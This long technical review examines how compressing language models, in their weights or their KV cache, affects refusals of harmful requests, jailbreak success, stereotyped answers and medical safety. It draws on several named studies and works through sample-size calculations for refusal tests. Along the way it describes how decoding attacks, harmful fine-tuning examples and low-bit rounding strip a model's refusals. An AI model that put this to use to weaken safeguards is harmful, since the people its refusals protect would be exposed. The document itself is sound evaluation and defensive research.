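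Five linguists also graded answers from four versions of Llama by hand. The share of safe answers was 11.8 points lower for the 2-bit QUIP# copy than for the 16-bit original. Unsafe answers accounted for 6.1 points of the difference, and gibberish or repeated text for 5.6.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Their attack success rates for Llama before and after compression come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. The rate of 0.3 percent before compression is for ordinary requests, while the rate of 42.4 percent after 4-bit AWQ is for a decoding attack, which changes how randomly the model picks its words in the hope of finding settings at which it stops refusing.

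Under the same attack and settings, the 16-bit Llama had an attack success rate of 25.1 percent, so compression raised the rate by 17.3 percentage points. Across all six settings tested, 4-bit AWQ raised it by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama (11.8 on average) and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma.

In the matched figures, 8-bit AWQ added an average of 10.0 points for Llama, and Gemma's 8-bit and 4-bit results were almost identical. The damage from rounding should nearly vanish at 8 bits, because the rounding step is a sixteenth of its size at 4 bits. Some other difference between the compressed and uncompressed runs, such as the software, may therefore have caused much of the increase.

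Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that retrain the model while compressing it. With ordinary chat data, Llama's attack success rate rose from 0.3 percent to between 16.9 and 42.3 percent at 4 bits, depending on the method. With ten openly harmful examples, it rose to between 71.2 and 85.3 percent. Rounding and retraining both contribute to these increases. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an attempt to separate them by running the same fine-tuning process on text that the models had written themselves. Safety then fell only slightly, so the new content in ordinary training data probably causes most of the loss of safety.

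One of the three methods, LLM-QAT, is a form of quantization-aware training, but it still raised the attack success rate against Llama to 16.9 percent. Training with rounding in place does not preserve refusals if it happens after the safety training and uses data chosen only to keep the model useful. For gpt-oss, OpenAI introduced the rounding before the safety training.

### Repairing a compressed copy

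Q-resafe is also the name of the researchers' method for restoring lost refusals. It sends a set of prompts to both the original and the compressed copy, and labels the original's answer as preferred and the compressed copy's as rejected. It then trains the compressed copy to make the preferred answers more likely, changing only the weights that matter most. The score for each weight w is

importance = |w × slope of the loss with respect to w|

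where the loss is high when the model finds a given answer unlikely. A weight scores high if it is large and a small change to it would alter the answer's probability. By default, the method updates the top 60 percent of weights.

After this repair, a 4-bit Llama trained on ordinary chat data had an attack success rate of 1.8 percent, and the repair took 1.2 processor-hours. Updating every weight brought the rate to 1.6 percent but took 2.1 hours, while updating only the top 20 percent of weights left it at 13.9 percent. At 2 bits, the repaired copy still answered 12.4 percent of harmful requests.

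For AWQ, the researchers skipped the training and kept the most important weights at 16 bits, which brought Llama to within 1.3 points of the original at all six settings. They label the result 4-bit, but if they kept their default 60 percent of weights at 16 bits, the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, making the model nearly three times the size of a true 4-bit copy.

The repair needs a well-behaved original to learn from. For a 2-bit copy of Kimi K3, that would be Moonshot's own 4-bit release.

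### Fifty-one copies of six small models

People who publish compressed copies of a model often check that the text still reads well and assume that the refusals have survived too. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested that assumption on 51 compressed copies of six models of about 1 billion to 8 billion weights. There were 40 GGUF copies at seven levels of precision, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits. Kadadekar compared each copy with the 16-bit original or, where there was no 16-bit version, with the most precise copy available.

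Every copy received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer with a reference text, and a coherence score. The safety prompts covered refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. All the refusal losses Kadadekar lists are multiples of 1/220, so the refusal rates are probably based on about 220 prompts per copy.

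The table shows the results by format. In the GGUF names, the digit after Q is the nominal number of bits. The last column gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in percentage points, as scored by an AI judge.

| Format | Compressed copies | Rejected as unsafe to deploy | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
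| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 5 | 51.4 |

Three of these formats are nominally 4-bit, but their results differed widely. Q4_K_M, the most common format in SentinelLABS's scan of Ollama servers, barely changed how often any of the six models refused. AWQ and GPTQ copies of some of the same models lost most of their refusals. A report on a refusal test therefore has to name the format as well as the number of bits.

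Kadadekar calls a compressed copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 copies met that definition, and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies tested.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
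| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them. The two copies of Qwen2.5-7B are the only others, so they were presumably the ones that passed.

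Rounding cannot plausibly make a model of this size write better, so the eight-point gain in BERTScore probably reflects some change in the style or length of the answers. This weakens the claim that those copies kept their quality, but it strengthens Kadadekar's practical point, because a publisher who relied on the score would have approved them.

Kadadekar also looked for a link between quality and safety within each model. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, a given pair would have mixed signs across the six models 97 percent of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5^6), so about 35 of the 36 pairs would be mixed by chance. The result rules out a strong link that holds for every model but shows little more.

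The large refusal losses do not seem to depend on the choice of judge. Kadadekar had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, regrade 11,470 of the answers. Its grades matched the first judge's on 89.9 percent of them, and all ten copies in the table stayed in their categories. Keyword matching was less reliable. *Technical Report 142*, an account of the same project, lists keyword-based safety measures for all 51 copies alongside the judge's. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Mistral's losses of 11 to 16 points are therefore less certain than the Llama losses of more than 60.

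The copies that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four measures of this drift into a warning score, which flagged all ten copies in the table and cleared 23 others. Kadadekar fitted the score to the same copies it classified, so it may work less well on others. It also saves little effort, because computing it requires sending the copy harmful requests and collecting the refusals, which is most of the work of measuring the refusal rate.

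### Nine models, three precisions and six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0; at 0, a model always picks its most likely next word. They completed 161 of the 162 combinations. Six AI models jointly judged about 322,000 responses, or 2,000 per combination.

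At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before compression. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit compression can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

Temperature affected consistency more than it affected the average attack success rate. For vulnerable models, higher temperatures made the outcome of a request much less predictable, even where the average changed little. The measure of instability reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1.0. A user who gets a refusal from such a model may only have to ask again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful on average in every case,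 but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

Prasad and Pal also asked whether compression and temperature make each other worse. In its simplest form, the interaction between two changes is

interaction = effect of both together − effect of compression alone − effect of temperature alone

Compression and a higher temperature do not interact if, for example, they add 5 and 4 points to the attack success rate separately and 9 points together. The researchers' own interaction index, which is positive when the two changes compound each other, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so in most cases the changes together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. A tester can therefore study the two settings separately without missing much, at least for models like these.

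### Why the results disagree

All four experiments included 4-bit AWQ, so the choice of compression method cannot fully explain why their results differ. Mistral-7B lost 1.7 points with AWQ in the test by Kharinaev and colleagues and 15.9 in the one by Kadadekar. Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success for most models, while Chen and colleagues found an increase for both of theirs. Even two AWQ copies of the same model can differ if their makers used different sample text or settings.

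The models' size and safety training probably explain part of the disagreement. The largest losses were in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, which have about 1 and 3 billion weights, and the one clear failure Prasad and Pal found was in a model with 3 billion. But the effect of size is hard to separate from the strength of the original safeguards. If a model only just refuses many requests at 16 bits, a small change is enough to make it answer them, whatever its size.

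Many of the alarming results also come from older models. Chen and colleagues used Llama 2, from 2023, and the first generation of Gemma. None of these experiments compares an old and a new model of the same size from the same developer, so they cannot show whether newer safety training withstands rounding better.

The choice of requests matters for the same reason. If every request is blatantly harmful, a model may refuse by such a wide margin that rounding makes no difference. Requests near the refusal boundary reveal smaller shifts. Llama, for example, dropped 0.6 points on the easy set and 3.6 on the hard one. A compression test for gpt-oss-120b should therefore include requests like those in OpenAI's harder test set.

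Software differences could explain some of the largest losses Kadadekar measured. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through Ollama, which applies a prompt template automatically, and used separate software libraries for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. A wrong template, which ruined the programming scores of two files that Patodiya tested, could presumably disrupt refusals too. The gap between Q4_K_M and AWQ may therefore partly reflect the change in software. To separate that effect from the effect of compression, a tester could expand the AWQ weights to 16 bits and run them in the same program as the original.

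Finally, the studies count different things. Kharinaev and colleagues counted safe answers, which include harmless answers to harmful questions, while Kadadekar counted refusals. Kharinaev's group also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test that some people use to measure safety. A copy of Llama with its refusals deliberately removed scored 73.9 percent, the same as the original. A compressed copy could likewise keep its score on such a test even if it stopped refusing altogether.

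### Compressing the model's short-term memory

The most detailed explanation of lost refusals comes from research on a different kind of compression, which shrinks a model's KV cache and leaves its weights unchanged. The cache stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. In long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than anything else, and many hosts save space by rounding these numbers.

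Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts. They looked at each request that the model had refused with a 16-bit cache and checked whether it still refused:

flip rate = refusals that became compliance / all refusals with the 16-bit cache

Refusals often collapsed suddenly, at a precision that varied by model. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8 percent with a 2-bit one. Llama-3.1's refusals also collapsed only at 2 bits, where it lost 58.1 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B's began to collapse at 6 bits, and it had lost 90.3 percent by 4 bits. Kadadekar's copies of that model had tolerated 4-bit weights comparatively well, so a model that keeps its refusals under one kind of compression may lose them under the other.

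Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, sometimes rose only slightly when a model lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose only 3 percent. But Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose enormously as its refusals disappeared, so a host would have noticed the problem.

The problem also appeared in the serving software vLLM. With an 8-bit floating-point cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals in one variant of the format and 7.1 percent in a more precise one. Models released at 4 bits, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3, can also be affected, because a host can run the released weights unchanged and still weaken refusals by compressing the cache. Reports of refusal tests should therefore give the precision of both the cache and the weights.

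### How rounding might erase refusals

Xu and colleagues start from earlier research which found that refusing depends on a small number of directions in a model's activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. A direction here is a particular pattern across thousands of numbers. If the refusal pattern is faint compared with everything else in the activations, rounding errors can drown it out while leaving the rest intact. They express this as

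signal-to-noise ratio for refusals = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

where α is the strength of the refusal pattern, per dimension, relative to the average. Suppose the overall signal is 1,000 times as strong as the rounding noise. If α is 0.001, the refusal signal is no stronger than the noise. Perplexity reflects the whole set of activations, so it would hardly move.

They also explain why some models are more fragile than others. A few channels (positions in the lists of keys and values) have a much wider range than the rest. If all channels share one rounding step, these outliers make the step large, just as a single large weight does for its group. A refusal pattern in the narrow channels then loses most of its detail. Giving each channel its own step should restore it, which the researchers measured as

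reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate steps / flip rate with a shared step)

The reduction was 76.9 percent for Mistral-7B. It was smaller in other models, which suggests that the refusal pattern runs partly through the outlier channels, where finer steps help less. The measure correctly predicted which kind of repair would work for all nine main models and for a tenth model that the researchers had held back. The best repairs recovered up to 97 percent of lost refusals.

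This is fairly good evidence about the cache, because changing the size of the rounding steps in one layer changed the refusals as the theory predicts. The theory's numbers are less certain. Xu and colleagues say that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain their results, if refusal patterns are that faint.

The evidence for the same mechanism in compressed weights is much weaker. Kadadekar ran four internal checks on the 16-bit originals and their AWQ and GPTQ versions, 17 copies in all. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true of copies that kept refusing and copies that stopped. The refusal direction was nearly unchanged in every compressed copy (similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), even though some of those copies had lost more than half their refusals. The other two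 checks, on the model's confidence and its choice of first word, did not identify the dangerous copies either.

Rounding seems to affect the parts of a model involved in refusing somewhat more than other parts, but no internal measurement yet predicts which compressed weights will fail, so testers still have to send the harmful requests.

### No results for the largest models

The largest model with a stated size in these experiments, Qwen-2.5-72B in the cache study, lost 98.4 percent of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, so size alone does not protect a model from extreme compression. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, where Mistral-7B had already begun to lose them. The studies by Kharinaev, Chen and Kadadekar tested compressed weights only in models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

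Kimi K3 has roughly 350 times as many weights, and gpt-oss-120b about 15 times as many. Large models generally lose less capability to rounding, and their refusals may also hold up better, but none of these researchers tested that. The comparison for both models would also have to start from 4 bits. The relevant copies are Unsloth's 1-bit and 2-bit versions of K3 and NVIDIA's conversion to another 4-bit format, and neither company's published results for them include a refusal rate.

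### How many requests a refusal test needs

Small changes in refusal rates are hard to detect. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests at 16 bits and 92 percent at 4 bits. That means 8 harmful answers per hundred requests instead of 5, an increase of 60 percent. The number of requests that a tester has to send to each copy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

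where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when the copies are really the same, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The formula assumes that each copy gets its own random sample of requests. If both get the same ones, the tester can compare the answers request by request. Let b be the share of requests that only the original refuses, and c the share that only the compressed copy refuses. The number becomes

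n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 4 percent of requests flip from refusal to compliance and 1 percent flip the other way, the net loss is again 3 points, but 428 requests are enough. If all the flips go in one direction, about 254 are enough. Pairing helps because most requests get the same result from both copies, which adds no noise to the comparison. If the two copies' answers were unrelated, the formula would give 1,055 again.

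| Refusal rate falls from 95 percent to | Separate requests, per copy | Same requests, 1 percent flipping the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 94 percent | 8,146 | 2,345 |
| 92 percent | 1,055 | 428 |
| 90 percent | 432 | 212 |
| 88 percent | 245 | 137 |
| 85 percent | 138 | 87 |

With about 220 prompts per copy, Kadadekar could reliably detect a fall from 95 to about 87.5 percent in an unpaired comparison. The losses of 20 to 68 points are far too large to be due to chance. But the changes for Q4_K_M, the most widely used format, were at most 2.7 points, or six prompts, which is consistent with no effect but also with a real loss of several points.

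The 1,067 questions that Kharinaev and colleagues used are about enough to distinguish 95 percent from 92 percent without pairing. Chance does not readily explain AWQ's loss of 3.6 points on Llama, but it could explain the loss of 1.7 points on Mistral. Prasad and Pal's 2,000 responses per combination could reveal a change of about 2 points if each response answered a different request, but repeated answers to the same request add less information.

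Grading errors by the judge increase the number of requests needed to detect a difference between two copies. Suppose a judge misgrades 8 percent of answers in each direction, in line with the 92 percent agreement that Kharinaev and colleagues report. True refusal rates of 95 and 92 percent then appear as 87.8 and 85.3 percent, and detecting the difference takes about 2,870 separate requests per copy instead of 1,055. A few hours of human grading on the answers where the two copies differ may help more than another thousand prompts.

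Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of compression. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and found that a model could refuse a request on one run and answer it on another. A tester who counts only the refusals that turn into compliance will therefore find some even between two runs of the same copy. Running the original model twice shows how many flips to expect without compression, and counting flips in both directions keeps random ones from being mistaken for a loss of refusals.

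A test that finds no difference is evidence that two copies refuse equally often only if it was large enough to detect a difference. Anyone claiming that compression did no harm should first choose the largest drop in the refusal rate they would accept, then show that the data rule out a larger one. If both copies really refuse 95 percent of requests, ruling out a drop of 3 percentage points takes about 650 separate requests per copy, at the same 80 percent power and a one-sided 5 percent risk of error.

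## Bias and medical safety: failures that refusal tests do not show

Refusal tests, however large, cover only requests that a model should decline. Answers to ordinary requests can also cause harm, such as a landlord's question about late rent or a patient's question about symptoms. Two studies from 2026 tested compressed copies of models on both kinds of request, and in each, compression looked harmless on some measures and damaging on others.

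### Stereotypes in answers to open questions

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) is the larger study of bias. Ferrara published it in July and revised it heavily on December 1. The July version centres on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, which Ferrara ran at 16 bits and in two compressed files that average 5.2 and 2.8 bits per weight. He also tested Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developer trained from Qwen3.6-27B. Bonsai's developer chose its low precision, as gpt-oss's developer did, and Bonsai's behaviour may reflect the extra training as well as the rounding. Ferrara repeated part of the work on Gemma-4-31B and screened five smaller models.

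Three standard checks served as controls. The first counts refusals of harmful requests, and the second counts refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious. The third, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the version Ferrara used, the text never gives enough information to choose between the people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

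To test open-ended answers, he used 320 requests from the MBTP benchmark, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each request touches on a stereotype without asking for one. In one, a landlord asks about tenants who are behind on rent and mentions that some are students and others middle-aged. An AI judge decides whether the model's answer endorses the stereotype. The table gives the July results in percent, with Bonsai in the last column.

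| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Open answers endorsing a stereotype, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | not measured | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| The same, Qwen3-8B as judge | not measured | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

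All three controls changed by less than one point. Yet at every precision tested, Claude judged about a quarter of the open answers to contain a stereotype. Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the model it was grading, flagged far fewer, but its rate nearly doubled as precision fell. On a smaller set of answers, two judges from other families agreed fairly well with each other, while Qwen3-8B's grades were uncorrelated with either. The rate of one in four is therefore more credible than the rising trend.

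The July results have no open-ended rate for the 16-bit original, so they could not show whether compression had caused any of this bias.

### How much of the bias compression added

In the December version, Ferrara measured the missing baseline. Qwen endorsed the stereotype in 29.5 percent of MBTP answers at 16 bits and in 30 to 32 percent after compression. The part due to compression is

added bias = rate in the compressed copy − rate in the 16-bit original

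or 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. More than nine tenths of the bias was already there. (The two versions used different grading rubrics, so the December rates can't be compared with those from July.) An open-ended test of the original would have found nearly all of it, while the three standard checks would have missed it at any precision.

Compression did do damage at very low precision, most clearly on a second benchmark, CEB. In CEB, the model continues an article whose opening contains a stereotype. Ferrara counts a rebuttal when the model declines to continue or writes a correction into the text. One opening describes 70-year-olds as isolated and overlooked. The 16-bit Qwen called this only half the story, while the 2.8-bit copy elaborated on how technology leaves the elderly behind.

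The table shows the percentage of answers that declined or corrected the stereotype, as judged by Claude. The labels are taken from the files, which usually average more bits than their labels suggest.

| Copy | Declined | Corrected | All rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 bits | 26.1 | 59.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen, Q4 | 27.4 | 59.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen, Q3 | 18.6 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen, IQ2 (2.8 bits) | 17.3 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
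| Qwen, IQ1_M | 9.7 | 22.2 | 31.9 |
| Bonsai (1.1 bits) | 2.9 | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| Gemma, 16 bits | 10.6 | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma, Q3 | 10.5 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, IQ2 (2.2 bits) | 7.5 | 28.3 | 35.8 |

Rebuttals stayed within 5 points of the original in copies with at least 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points in every copy with 2.8 bits or fewer.

In about a quarter of its answers, the 2.8-bit Qwen repeated the opening and stopped. It endorsed stereotypes no more often than the original, and among the answers where it kept writing, rebuttals fell by only 3 points. Bonsai and the 2.2-bit Gemma kept writing, but their endorsement rates rose by 20 points and 17 points, respectively. A reader would notice Qwen's repetition at once but might take the other two models' endorsements for normal output. Bonsai also rebutted stereotypes less often on MBTP, but its endorsement rate there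 barely changed because its answers mostly went along with the loaded request without stating the stereotype.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how often a model challenges stereotypes. The Q3 copy of Qwen declined 7.5 points less often than the original but wrote corrections 7.5 points more often, so it challenged stereotypes just as often overall. A test that counts only refusals would report a drop of more than a quarter.

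The size of these losses depends on the judge. A human annotator labelled 80 of the English answers. After weighting them to represent the whole set, Ferrara estimated that the annotator would count 47 percent as rebuttals and Claude would count 76 percent, so the rebuttal rates in the table are probably too high. The two were much closer on endorsements, at 14.8 percent for the annotator and 14.1 percent for Claude. When Ferrara required a second judge, Gemini, to agree, the 2.8-bit Qwen still lost 23.4 points, but the 2.2-bit Gemma's loss fell from about 28 points to 12.5.

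Gemini's grading also changed partway through the work. When Ferrara had it regrade 150 answers a day after the first grading, it removed 24 of its 75 endorsement labels. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program he used to access it. He regenerated the Q4 copy's answers and had them graded after the update. By Gemini's labels, endorsement fell 7 points from the original, while Claude's labels showed no real change. A tester who grades the original one week and the compressed copy the next can therefore mistake a change in the judge for an effect of compression. An evaluation report should give the judge's version and the grading dates along with the model's precision.

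### Narrow and wide margins

In the July version, Ferrara offered a theory of why compression might spare refusals and multiple-choice answers but not open-ended ones. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the unbiased continuation over the biased one, and σ the typical size of the shift that rounding causes in that margin. The chance that rounding reverses the choice is

P(reversal) = Φ(−m / σ)

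where Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below x. Each bit removed doubles σ.

If σ is 1 at some precision, a choice with a margin of 1 reverses 15.9 percent of the time, and a choice with a margin of 4 reverses 0.003 percent of the time. With one bit less, σ is 2, and the chances rise to 30.9 and 2.3 percent. Ferrara suggests that safety training rewards refusals directly and gives them wide margins, while few developers train a model to avoid introducing an unprompted stereotype in the middle of a long answer.

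The theory would also fit the large refusal losses in some of Kadadekar's small models. But nobody has measured the margins, and Ferrara acknowledges that the three points he plotted could not confirm the formula. The December results fit it only in part. Damage stayed small down to 4 bits and then grew quickly, as the formula allows. But when a copy repeats its prompt and stops, the damage goes beyond changing a close choice between two continuations.

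### Medical accuracy and medical refusals

Hospitals often cannot send patient records to an outside service, so they have reason to run a compressed model on their own hardware. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models suited to this use, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and compared the 16-bit version of each with GPTQ copies at 8 and 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are general models, while BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and Med42-8B had extra medical training.

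MedQA and MedMCQA consist of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and Med-HALT tests whether a model can spot false medical answers. HealthBench scores a model's responses to conversations about health against criteria written by physicians. MedSafetyBench contains 450 requests for help that would violate medical ethics and counts how many the model refuses.

Twagirayezu and Mitra report losses as relative changes:

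relative change = (compressed score − 16-bit score) / 16-bit score

The reported relative falls of 23.0 percent on HealthBench and 28.3 percent on MedSafetyBench are similar, but in percentage points one fall is about four times as large as the other.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 49.4 | 38.0 | −23.0% | −11.4 |
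| Meditron-7B, MedSafetyBench | 10.2 | 7.3 | −28.3% | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedSafetyBench | 37.3 | 30.7 | −17.8% | −6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA | 59.6 | 58.9 | −1.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedMCQA | 29.7 | 29.2 | −1.7% | −0.5 |
| BioMistral-7B, MedMCQA | 21.3 | 17.1 | −19.7% | −4.2 |

Meditron refused about 46 of the 450 requests before compression and 33 after. That difference could be chance, and the main finding is that Meditron refused very few requests at either precision. Refusal rates differed much more between models than they changed with compression, ranging from 10.2 to 74.9 percent at 16 bits.

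Qwen lost the most refusals in absolute terms, about 30 of 168, although its exam scores hardly changed. Both results are possible because the tests measure different behaviour. An exam score changes only when rounding makes a different option the most likely, while a refusal depends on whether the model treats a request as unethical. Qwen declined only 37 percent of the requests at 16 bits, so it may have been close to answering many of those it refused. Twagirayezu and Mitra did not test this explanation. They also identified refusals by keywords, so a copy that began to correct users instead of declining, as Ferrara's Q3 copy of Qwen did, would appear to have become less safe.

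The HealthBench result has a different weakness because each model graded its own answers. For the 4-bit Llama, compression could therefore affect both the answers and the grading. Med42's score rose by 9.3 percent after compression, which the researchers attribute to self-grading. Using the same outside judge for both copies would remove this problem. The 26.8 percent fall in Qwen's score on emergencies comes from only 19 conversations. Llama showed the reverse pattern, losing 2.6 percent on emergencies and 23.0 percent overall.

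At 8 bits, no multiple-choice score fell by more than 1.9 percent, and the researchers call that precision universally safe. Llama's HealthBench score fell by 3.5 percent in the same study, which is a little less reassuring.

### Two repairs that moved the damage elsewhere

To recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits, Twagirayezu and Mitra first compressed the models again, guiding the rounding with 128 MedQA training questions instead of Wikipedia text. BioMistral's MedMCQA score rose from 19.7 percent below its 16-bit level to 10.3 percent above it. But Med42's MedQA score fell from 56.9 to 26.6 percent, and Llama's fell from 53.1 to 26.9 percent.

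The other repair left the 4-bit weights in place and trained a small set of additional weights on 1,000 MedQA questions. MedMCQA scores improved in four of the five models, with Llama's rising from 15.8 to 36.0 percent. MedQA scores fell again, by 26 percent for Med42 and 24 percent for BioMistral compared with the 16-bit originals.

The researchers attribute the trade-off to fitting a compressed model to a narrow set of examples, which improves some abilities and weakens others. That is plausible in general, but here the examples came from MedQA, the very test on which the models got worse. Given the scores, a simpler cause may have contributed, namely a change in the format of the models' answers. MedQA has four options per question, so 26.6 percent is about what guessing would produce, and Llama's original MedMCQA score of 17.8 percent is below that level. A model can score this badly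 if the grading program misreads its answers. If the repairs changed the answer format, they could have raised one score and lowered the other with little change in medical knowledge.

Neither repair was followed by a new refusal test. Even training on ordinary data can weaken refusals, so a hospital that repaired its model's accuracy this way would have to run MedSafetyBench again rather than rely on the earlier result.

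### Should auditors test the compressed build?

Ferrara argued in his August essay that audits should cover the compressed build because that is what people use. He asked that evaluations state the precision and configuration tested, that auditors re-test compressed builds for bias, and that any test used for certification include long open-ended answers in several languages. He also argued that the problem would persist without intervention, because people who calibrate compressed builds choose sample text that preserves ability rather than fairness.

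The premise is sound for home users, since most of the copies in SentinelLABS's scan were 4-bit. It applies less to gpt-oss and Kimi K3, because an audit of the developer's own release already tests a 4-bit model. Ferrara's evidence in August also supported his request for better tests more than his request for different copies, as the December baseline later showed. The essay also wrongly says that precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. His measurements show that files labelled 4-bit or 2-bit usually hold more bits than their labels indicate. The factors match the ratio of 16 bits to the sizes of his compressed builds (16 / 5.2 = 3.1 and 16 / 1.13 = 14.2), so they seem to describe the compression itself.

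Nobody could audit every copy. With 320 questions and five answers to each, one copy needs 1,600 graded answers, and the 200,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face would need 320 million. Auditors could test only the compressed copies that a model's developer publishes, which would give them a short list and someone who can fix the faults. But they would miss many of the copies in use, and they would have missed the seven broken files that Patodiya found, which came from Ollama's official library and not from the models' developers.

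Quick screening can cover more copies. Patodiya's programming check takes roughly two and a half hours to run on all the official files in that audit, though it shows only whether a file works. Kadadekar's warning score covers only refusals and has to be recalibrated for other software.

Detecting a large loss of rebuttals also takes few answers. By the sample-size formula used above for refusals, about 47 answers per copy are enough to detect a fall in rebuttals from 85.6 to 60.9 percent, the loss in the 2.8-bit Qwen. Detecting a rise in endorsement from 29.5 to 32 percent takes more than 5,300 answers per copy. An auditor could therefore send a hundred article openings to every popular copy below 4 bits and run the long test only on those that fail. Imperfect judges and repeated answers to the same opening would raise both sample sizes.

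On average, and at 4 bits or more, Ferrara's December results largely support the other objection, that the effect of compression may be too small to justify the trouble. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with 50 compressed copies, on 13 sets of questions about bias. Where average scores showed no significant change, up to 21 percent of individual answers still switched between biased and unbiased. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1 percent for others. These are the extremes among many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates them, and the automatic grader was unreliable on some of the open-ended sets.

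In the same experiments, answers the original model was uncertain about changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones, which suggests a way to choose questions for a screening test. An auditor could measure the original's uncertainty once, keep the questions where it was highest, and use them on every compressed copy. Answers to these questions would change more often than users experience, so the results could rank copies for further testing but not estimate typical bias. The method also relies on fixed-option questions, where uncertainty is easy to measure.

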